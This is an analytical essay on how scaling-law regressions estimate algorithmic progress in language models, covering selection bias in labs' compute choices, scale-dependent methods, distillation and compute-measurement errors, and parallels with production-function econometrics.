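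Methods can also work better at some scales than at others. The researcher who commented on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* says that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that developers have little reason to fix this. Small models would then have poorer methods for their size, making c positive. Mertens and colleagues suggest that small models may instead be better optimised, because developers can experiment and tune more easily at small scale.

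Errors in the compute figures push c downward. If someone overestimates a model's compute, its training run looks larger and the model looks less efficient than it is. This would happen even if labs chose the size of their training runs at random. GPT-4.5 is a possible example, because its compute is an outsider's estimate. The decomposition by Mertens and colleagues measures each model's efficiency relative to its developer's other models. On this measure, GPT-4.5 is about 44 times less efficient than Meta's Llama 2 70B. OpenAI may have got unusually little out of its compute, or the compute estimate may be too high.

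There is little direct evidence on the sign of c. The efficiency gap that Mertens and colleagues found between developers of large and small models suggests that c is negative, but the gap is not statistically significant. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the regression on compute and date implies a compute coefficient of about 0.12, while the average within Meta's Llama families is 0.168. If the Llama figure is right for all labs, 1 + c/V is about 0.7, so c is negative. With compute growing fourfold a year, Whitfill's formula then reduces the regression's estimate of progress from 20-fold to roughly sixfold, which is also what the study found with the Llama slope. But the slope for Llama 3.1 alone is 0.12, and using that figure gives no indication of bias.

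### Is progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill also tries to estimate the size of the bias from real data. Controlled sweeps, which are free of selection, give a β of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found a β of about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the date coefficient divided by β, Whitfill infers that Ho and colleagues' study may overstate progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many reasons other than selection. In the Epoch AI review, Ho likewise says that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

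Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated β at 0.285. The figure of 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, fitted the same formula again and got 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the original value, the gap would be sevenfold. Besiroglu and Erdil also co-wrote the 2024 study, so they helped to produce both the high estimate and the low one.

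Ho and colleagues noticed that their exponents were much lower than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and close to those of Kaplan and colleagues. They attribute this to the range of compute in their data. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The two earlier studies' curves have similar slopes over much of this range and diverge strongly only outside it, so it is hard to tell them apart with these data.

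Another possible reason is that their main equation leaves out E, the loss of an ideal predictor. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.82, and more data can reduce only the loss above that level. Their formula implies that, for a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, 1 per cent more data lowers the total loss by 0.10 per cent at a billion tokens, 0.06 per cent at 10 billion and 0.03 per cent at 100 billion. Fitting an equation without E to such models would therefore give an exponent far below 0.37, even if an experimenter had set the size of every run.

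Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because adding E to their equation barely changed the exponents. But that fit put E at about zero, so it does not show what the exponents would be if E were close to 1.8. Leaving out E lowers the date coefficient and the data coefficient in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio, which is the estimated rate of progress, could be about right even though β is far too low.

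The formulas in Whitfill's note make it possible to check whether selection alone could explain the gap. The note does not make this calculation. Its factor of nine corrects β but leaves the date coefficient as it is, although selection biases both. Solving for the true rate of progress gives

r = r̂(1 + c/V) + g·c/V

In the 2024 study, the date coefficient for data is 0.036 and β̂ is 0.040, so r̂ is 0.9 a year. If selection alone had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, then 1 + c/V would be 0.11 and c/V would be −0.89. The first term would then be 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.10, and the second would be −0.89g. Whitfill does not report g, but the two simulation results imply a value of about 0.95, or datasets growing about 2.6-fold a year. The true rate of progress would then be 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75, so methods would have become about half as good every year, even though the transformer was introduced during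 this period.

According to the study's coefficients, the logarithm of the data term fell by a total of 0.036 + 0.040 × 0.95 = 0.074 a year. If β were 0.37, the growth of datasets alone would have lowered it by 0.35 a year, and methods would have had to get much worse to account for the difference. With a β of 0.285, the implied rate of progress is still negative, at −0.69. For progress to be positive with a β of 0.37, datasets would have had to grow by less than about 12 per cent a year.

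Selection therefore cannot explain the whole gap, at least in Whitfill's simplified one-input model. Sampling error does not change this. Even if the date coefficient and β̂ were both at the top of their 95 per cent intervals (0.080 and 0.062 respectively), the largest β compatible with any progress would be about 0.15.

Much weaker selection could still make the estimate badly wrong. Using the study's central figures, the rate of progress would be zero if the true β were 0.078, about twice the estimate. If the true β were 0.053, which is within the study's 95 per cent interval, the rate would be 0.45 instead of 0.9, and the yearly saving in data would be about 1.6-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

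## Does more compute itself produce better algorithms?

Whitfill's argument is about labs that choose their compute knowing how good their methods are. Having more compute may also make a lab's methods better. An estimate of algorithmic progress might then be correct about the past but a poor guide to how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

Compute could improve methods in at least three ways. Some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a lab gets more out of them just by scaling up. A larger compute budget also lets researchers run more experiments to find better methods. And labs that expect to train large models have a reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. Most of the evidence concerns methods whose savings grow with scale.

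### Methods that save more at larger scale

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the innovations behind this figure. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative and measuring how the compute needed to reach a fixed loss changed.

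The largest saving from any single component was a factor of 1.87, which came from moving the normalisation step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) earlier in each layer. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) saved a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding token order saved a factor of 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

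The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate results implies that four newer components together make a transformer 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold. The modern transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main type of recurrent network before the transformer. Including rough estimates from other papers for better data, tokenisers and one further change of architecture brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

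Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They fitted

L − 1.9 = a / C^s

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss of an ideal predictor. The exponent s came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The components that researchers added to the transformer after 2017 therefore give a roughly constant saving, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing. To get within 3.4 of the ideal loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. According to the fitted exponents, the advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

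The other change whose value grows with scale is Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the proportions of data and parameters. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on this correction. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law was true and calculated how much compute a lab would waste by following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues. They estimated a saving of only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. This counts as historical progress only if labs followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

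To compare these results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model on the 2023 trend. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the new proportions 3.7-fold and everything else about 2.6-fold, which multiply to roughly 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Data selection, tokenisers, smaller innovations or errors in the exponents could account for the remaining 6.5-fold gap.

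The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger. The fits also leave out everything below 10¹⁶ FLOP, so data spanning little more than one order of magnitude supports an extrapolation of almost five. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute, as the fitted exponents imply, the matching LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

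Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the total greatly. Even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25 per cent larger. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gave 6,930-fold. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total is more robust, because it held in all the sensitivity tests. The experiments also directly measured the growth of the transformer's advantage, at least over the range they covered.

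The 88 per cent could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a fixed twofold saving in compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the saving grows with compute, and predicts that it can exceed sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. However, that prediction is for a particular configuration, and research on how to scale these models has advanced since 2023, where Gundlach and colleagues' analysis ends.

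Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until training runs are large. They estimate from published results that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they surveyed each reduced training operations by less than a factor of two.

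Their own experiments gave less clear results. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, so their value did depend on scale. Two compute-dependent changes to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, made the smaller model need 1.5 and 1.9 times as much compute. With either change, the larger model needed about the same compute as without it. But the paper also reports that both changes gave the larger model a lower loss, which its formula should have counted as a saving. With only two model sizes and this inconsistency, the experiments add little to those of Gundlach and colleagues.

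A method can also be useful in small models and become more valuable with scale. The transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared, so researchers could have found it with little compute, even though its full value appeared only later.

### Larger budgets and more experiments

Experimental compute is the compute a lab uses for research runs other than the final training of a released model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that it made up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If more experiments lead to better methods, labs with larger overall budgets will tend to have both larger models and better methods. That would make the covariance in Whitfill's formula positive.

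*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute used doubled every year. But half of the 36 would still have been possible if each developer's compute had been capped at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or if its hardware had been capped at eight Nvidia H100 chips.

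This suggests that experimental compute matters for some innovations and hardly matters for others. The count does not show how much progress would still have happened, because it gives minor and major adjustments the same weight. The yearly doubling also does not prove that innovations have become harder to find, because researchers with more chips may just run larger experiments.

Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study by Sanderson and colleagues, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gains to such compute-dependent advances. Tom Davidson objects that labs can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few labs can now afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies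 that labs' idea of a small experiment has changed. A test on hundreds of H100s is small compared with training GPT-4, but far beyond what most independent researchers can afford.

The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues fits Josephson's view. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, suggests two reasons why it came only in 2022: the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it took an expensive set of large runs. Large experiments can also show that an idea is bad. Ho's review for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A lab that could run only small experiments would have trouble telling these from the ones worth keeping.

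### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple models in an appendix. In both, C stands for capability (not compute, as elsewhere), T for training compute and A for the quality of algorithms. The conventional model is

C = A · T

Better algorithms multiply capability by the same factor at every scale. The alternative is an extreme case of scale dependence:

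C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Raising A from 10 to 270 does nothing for a model with T = 5, but it makes a model 10 times as capable at T = 100 and 27 times as capable at T = 1,000.

Suppose that compute stops growing at T = 100, when A is 10, and that A keeps tripling every year.

| Years after compute stops growing | A | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
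|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

The two models give the same capability for two years. Then A overtakes T, and in the second model capability stays at T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. If compute had kept growing fourfold a year, A would never have caught up with T, and the models would have given the same capability every year. Data from a period of rapid scaling could therefore fit both models equally well, even though they make very different predictions about what happens when scaling stops.

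In the results of Gundlach and colleagues, the conventional model fails for the switch from LSTMs to transformers but fits the later changes to transformer components quite well, since these gave nearly the same compute saving at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues think these results conclusively refute the conventional model, but the truth probably lies somewhere between the two models, with some gains continuing at fixed compute.

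Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a rough comparison between progress with rising compute and progress with fixed compute, using figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues. As training compute rose, the amount needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7 months. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, that amount would have halved about every 13 months. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer, so it would have been much slower without a change of that size.

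But Cunningham and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that labs found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A lab with little compute has no reason to look for a method that helps only in very large training runs, and could not test one. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call it directed technical change when the resources that innovators have, or expect to have, influence what they invent.

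In that case, past innovations are weak evidence of how fast methods would improve at fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested components that modern language models use, and those components survived a period of rapid scaling. Their list would leave out methods that helped only small models or that researchers never looked for. The ceiling at T² would then apply only to the kind of algorithm that labs develop while compute is growing.

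Forethought adds that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress. Progress at fixed compute looks slower than the usual estimates suggest, but researchers may find more powerful methods than any so far if compute first grows far beyond today's levels.

### Why the regressions cannot settle the question

A regression on compute and date cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because compute rises over time. If labs release models at a steady rate over 11 years, compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and log compute has a variance of 4 around this trend, as in the earlier example, then date alone accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in log compute. Only the remaining 17 per cent can be used to separate the effect of compute from that of date.

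How much this matters depends on how compute improves methods. Some methods save more in larger runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which labs switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only scale until 2025, by which time the transformer's advantage has grown tenfold. According to the post, Ho and colleagues' approach would count this gain as algorithmic progress after 2018, even though no algorithm had improved.

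An analyst who measured every model against the LSTM's scaling curve would certainly make that mistake, but a regression would not necessarily do so. If every model after 2018 is a transformer, and sizes vary enough at each date, later models perform no better than earlier ones of the same size, and the fit correctly attributes the whole gain to compute. But Ho and colleagues' main equation gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. The fitted exponents are therefore a compromise between the two architectures, and the mix of models determines how much of the transformer's growing advantage is included in the date trend.

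The answer can depend on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method with increasing compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a fixed twofold saving.

The problem is worse if methods improve because the whole industry has more compute for experiments. Let C be training compute again, and let F be the industry's total compute. Suppose that the quality of methods, A, follows

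ln A = rt + n ln F

where r is the yearly improvement that would happen even if F stayed constant, and n is the elasticity of quality with respect to F. If F grows at a steady rate g, then ln F is just gt plus a constant. Performance is k(ln C + ln A), so the regression becomes

P = constant + k ln C + k(r + ng)t

The date coefficient divided by k gives r + ng, and the data cannot separate the two terms. Suppose the reported rate is threefold a year (r + ng = 1.10) and the industry's compute grows fourfold a year (g = 1.39). If compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving threefold a year if r = 1.10 and n = 0, but would stop improving if r = 0 and n = 0.79. Both cases give the same regression. Adding more models does not help, because F has only one value at each date.

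Researchers could separate r from n using a period in which the industry's compute departed from its trend. In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and attributes the improvement mainly to better data. That counts against the idea that methods improve only as training runs grow, but it does not rule out a role for experiments, because total compute may have kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and labs could have used the additional chips for research.

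## Are data and research staff any more exogenous than compute?

Labs choose their training data and research staff as well as their compute, often all three together, so data and staff are probably no more exogenous than compute. Most scaling regressions omit data quality and staff, so the effects of both end up in the date trend, the error or the estimated effect of compute. The compute figures are also incomplete, especially for models trained on a stronger model's outputs.

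### Parameters and tokens

Ho et al. (2024) estimate separate effects for parameters (N) and training tokens (D). This is difficult because labs choose the two together. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. If every lab used Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always rise in proportion. A regression could then estimate their combined effect but not their separate effects.

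Labs vary the ratio of parameters to tokens, so the two are not perfectly correlated. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much information is lost when two inputs are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, n observations tell us about as much about the inputs' separate effects as n(1 − ρ²) observations of uncorrelated inputs would. A correlation of 0.9 between log parameters and log tokens would reduce the 231 models in the 2024 study of language models to the equivalent of 44. Ho's review for Epoch AI describes what looks like this problem. The study attributed most progress to better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to better use of parameters. The estimate of the combined saving in compute was much more stable.

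Any separate estimate relies on models with an unusual ratio of tokens to parameters, and labs have reasons for choosing those ratios. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a lab that expects heavy use may train one on far more tokens than would make the best use of training compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. According to the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model with the best ratio could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute.

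A regression on compute alone would make such a model look like the product of poor methods, although its developer gave up training efficiency on purpose. If labs do this mostly with small models, the estimated effect of compute is too large. If the practice has spread over time, the regression understates progress in methods. The ratio may also depend on how good a lab's methods are, because a lab with better methods may expect its model to be more popular and so have more reason to make it cheap to run.

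### Data quality

Token counts don't measure the quality of training data, so a page of spam can count as much as a page of a textbook. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Labs have moved from mostly unfiltered web pages to text that they select, rewrite or commission to teach a model particular skills. Millidge thinks few changes to algorithms had a massive effect in the three years before the essay. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on good data.

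Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their architectures and training setups are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test. But training on more data also takes more compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge acknowledges presenting no detailed evidence and proposes an experiment that would train an old and a new architecture on old and new data, with compute fixed.

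*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. It combined seven model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. The training runs used 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and performance was the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

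Multiplying these two factors gives a 44-fold gain. But the joint gain reported in the article is 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The two gains therefore overlap, and data's share depends on which change an analyst counts first. If the analyst starts with the old recipe and old data, switching to the new data achieves most of the joint gain, and the new recipe then adds only about a quarter more.

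The experimenters set the compute themselves, so labs' choices of compute cannot have biased the result. But the result may not apply to frontier models. According to the article, small models have little capacity and benefit greatly from careful data filtering, while many architecture improvements only help in larger runs. The experiment also left out synthetic data (training text written by a model) and data from human experts.

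If all labs improved their data at the same rate, the date trend would include the gain, and the only problem would be calling it "algorithmic progress". The estimated effect of compute is biased if data quality also differs with compute among models of the same date. Millidge guesses that spending on data labelling grows about as fast as spending on compute, though from a much lower base. If the labs with the most compute also buy the best data, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the benefit of better data. But filtering leaves less text, so a lab with a very large training run may have to accept lower average quality or repeat the same text many times, which would bias the estimate downward.

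### Compute spent on a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. The small model can then reach a given performance with much less training compute of its own. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Developers can also use a strong model to write synthetic data for a weaker one. In both cases, analysts usually count only the compute used to train the resulting model, which makes its methods look more efficient than they are.

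Teacher models may explain part of the very high efficiency that Mertens and colleagues estimate for some developers. Microsoft and Nvidia, the two developers with the highest estimates, have both relied on teacher models, and Mertens and colleagues list them among the possible sources of a developer's advantage.

Nvidia's Minitron models show how large the omission can be. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) started with a 15.6-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. They removed its less important parts and retrained what was left to imitate the original. The smallest version has 4.2 billion parameters and needed 94 billion tokens of retraining. By the 6ND formula, the retraining took about 10^21.4 FLOP, the figure Mertens and colleagues also use. Training the original model took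 about 10^23.9 FLOP, more than 300 times as much.

Mertens and colleagues use Minitron as the end point of a trend in the compute needed to pass 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 passed that mark in early 2023 with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Minitron later did so with a fiftieth of that. Including the compute used to train Minitron's teacher raises its total about 300-fold, to about six times Flan-UL2's. In their regression, a 300-fold increase in compute corresponds to about 2.0 points of log-odds, while Nvidia's whole advantage is 1.4. Uncounted compute could therefore explain all of that advantage if Nvidia's other models in the data resemble Minitron.

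Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward one small model overstates what that model required, because a teacher can help train many models and is useful in its own right. Someone who already has the teacher needs 10^21.4 FLOP to train the small model. Muralidharan and colleagues report that each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch, but that compute for the whole family of three models fell only 1.8-fold.

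The teacher model can also belong to another company. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how Nvidia made two 4-billion-parameter models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Nvidia's compute records would not include the compute Meta used to train Llama.

Microsoft's case is less clear. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that Microsoft's earlier Phi models largely distilled the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and most of its training data comes from a stock of about 400 billion synthetic tokens. Generating these tokens once with a model that uses a trillion parameters per token would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as training Phi-4. Drafts and revisions would add to this, as would any share of the compute used to train the model that generated them.

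But phi-4 did more than copy its teacher. It scored 56 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 51 for GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues name as the teacher. It also did well on mathematics competitions held after Microsoft had finished collecting the training data. But on a test of factual recall, it scored 3 per cent against GPT-4o's 39. Some of Microsoft's measured efficiency probably reflects methods that work well for particular skills, and some reflects compute that OpenAI used.

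Efficiency gains from distillation also apply only to capabilities that existing models already have. Ho points out that if the largest existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can let a developer match its capabilities with less compute, but does not let the developer reach higher capabilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation does not explain all of the rapid progress in the published estimates, since according to Ho, some studies that try to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data still find very fast progress.

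Labs with little compute have the most reason to distil. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and examines whether distillation and talent can make up for such gaps. If the labs with the smallest budgets distil most, their models look unusually efficient, and regressions underestimate the effect of compute.

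### Errors in the compute figures

Even random errors in compute bias the estimates. Suppose that each recorded value of log compute equals the true value plus an error with variance σ², unrelated to anything else. As before, let V be the variance of true log compute around its trend. The estimated effect of compute is then

k̂ = k · V/(V + σ²)

Some of the apparent differences in compute are not real, so the estimated effect of compute is too small and the rest of the effect is attributed to the date term. If r is the true rate of progress and g is the growth rate of compute, both in logarithms, the estimated rate of progress is too high by (r + g)σ²/V.

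In the earlier example, methods improve threefold a year, compute grows fourfold and V is 4. If the recorded compute is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, estimated progress rises to fourfold a year, and if it is typically wrong by a factor of three, to more than sixfold. The overestimate is larger when the models are closer in size. With V equal to 1, errors of a factor of two turn threefold progress into tenfold. Giving each developer its own constant can also worsen the overestimate, because it removes real differences in compute between developers but leaves many of the errors.

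Some errors are not random. Mertens and colleagues record DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for its 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, 18 times less. The larger figure makes DeepSeek's methods look much worse than they are, and may help explain why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

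For the most recent models, the main gaps are post-training compute and training runs that companies do not disclose. Mertens and colleagues add fine-tuning tokens when developers report them, but most developers do not. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues rely on a third party's estimates of parameters or tokens. Leaving these models out does not change the main patterns in their results, but it removes some of the largest models.

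Estimates of the rate of progress will be too high if the records omit a growing share of compute, though omitting the same share for every model would not change them. Suppose that the records include only pre-training, and that post-training rises from 1 to 50 per cent of total compute over two years. Recorded compute then grows more slowly than actual compute, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and a true rate of progress of threefold a year would be estimated as 4.2-fold.

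### Research staff

Most scaling regressions include no measure of research staff. Industry-wide growth in staff therefore adds to the date trend, while staffing differences between labs go into the error term.

These regressions overestimate the effect of compute if skilled researchers gather at labs with plenty of it. This is plausible, since researchers can run more experiments at those labs and are probably paid more. The estimated rate of progress would then be too low, by Whitfill's argument. But a lab with little compute may hire especially good researchers to make up for it, which would bias the estimated rate of progress upward. It is unclear which pattern is more common.

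Adding headcount to the regression would not solve the problem. Headcount does not measure skill, and it is also endogenous, because a lab with good methods can attract both investors and new employees.

Erdil and colleagues study the step before this, in which research effort produces better methods. They use a formula from the economics of growth:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of some technology. I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort at a given moment, and β (not the scaling-law exponent) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort.

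Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. They converted gains in playing strength into savings in compute, with 100 rating points equal to about a twofold saving. They measured effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out changes to the engine, rather than by staff. Dividing the yearly growth in efficiency, 55 per cent, by the growth in tests, 23 per cent, gives a simple estimate of 2.4. The full model gives only 0.825. In this model, efficiency keeps improving even when effort stays constant, so the simple division attributes too much of the improvement to growth in effort.

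For four other software fields, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject:

| Field | Measure of effort | Simple ratio of growth rates | Returns in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.825 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
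| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The ranges for these four fields are 90 per cent intervals. They are wide because each field has only one figure for its long-run rate of progress, so the results depend heavily on prior assumptions. Erdil and colleagues also mention a possible source of error, which is that counting authors leaves out the compute researchers used for experiments. If compute grew along with the number of authors, some of the apparent returns to researchers are returns to compute. Scaling regressions include compute but leave out researchers, so they have the reverse problem.

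Research effort can also respond to progress. Erdil and colleagues warn that people may put more effort into an area when it looks promising. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. If they then ran more tests because further gains looked likely, the estimate of λ could be too high. It could be too low if they run more tests when improvements become hard to find. Erdil and colleagues find a statistically significant link between effort and progress (p = 0.004), but the link could disappear after correcting for this feedback.

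The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues could not find one that had enough data and was much more believable than assuming that effort is exogenous.

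## Should quantities or prices be taken as given?

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about how to measure the effect of an input that firms choose for themselves. Some regress output on the quantities of inputs, and others regress costs or purchases on prices. A small firm chooses its quantities but must accept the market price, so its prices are more likely to be exogenous than its quantities. When the supply of an input to a whole industry is fixed, the quantity is given and the price adjusts. Scaling-law studies compare models from individual labs, so the models' training compute can be endogenous even if the world's supply of AI chips is fixed.

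### Firms that know their own productivity

Much of the early work on this problem concerned farms. In 1944, Tintner and Brownlee fitted a production function to a sample of Iowa farms. According to Mundlak's *Production and Supply* (2001), they left out management because they had no satisfactory measure of it. Most scaling regressions leave out the quality of a lab's methods for the same reason.

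Marschak and Andrews pointed out in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (1944) that such regressions are biased because firms choose their inputs based on things they know about their own productivity that the analyst does not.

A model with one input shows how large the bias can be. Let y be the log of output and x the log of the quantity of the input:

y = αx + ω

Here ω is the firm's productivity, which the firm knows but the analyst does not. The elasticity α is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of input adds less output than the one before. If α is 0.1, multiplying the input by ten raises output by only 26 per cent.

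Let w be the log of the input's price relative to the price of output, and suppose that the firm cannot influence either price. To maximise profit, it buys more of the input until the last unit brings in only as much as it costs. The last unit adds α times the average output per unit, so the firm stops where

ln α + y − x = w

Substituting for y and solving for x gives

x = (ω − w + ln α)/(1 − α)

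A more productive firm therefore buys more, as does a firm that pays a lower price. If productivity and price are unrelated, the covariance of x with ω is Var(ω)/(1 − α), and the variance of x is (Var(ω) + Var(w))/(1 − α)². A regression of output on the input adds the ratio of the two to the true elasticity:

estimate = α + (1 − α) · Var(ω)/(Var(ω) + Var(w))

If productivity and log price have the same variance, an analyst would estimate an elasticity of 0.55 when the true value is 0.1. The analyst would then expect a tenfold increase in input to multiply output by 3.5, when it would actually raise output by 26 per cent.

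If all firms pay the same price for an input, the estimated elasticity is exactly 1, whatever the true elasticity. Every firm buys the input until output per unit of input falls to the same level, so a firm with twice the input also has twice the output. The larger firm produces more partly because it is more productive, but the analyst attributes the whole difference to the input.

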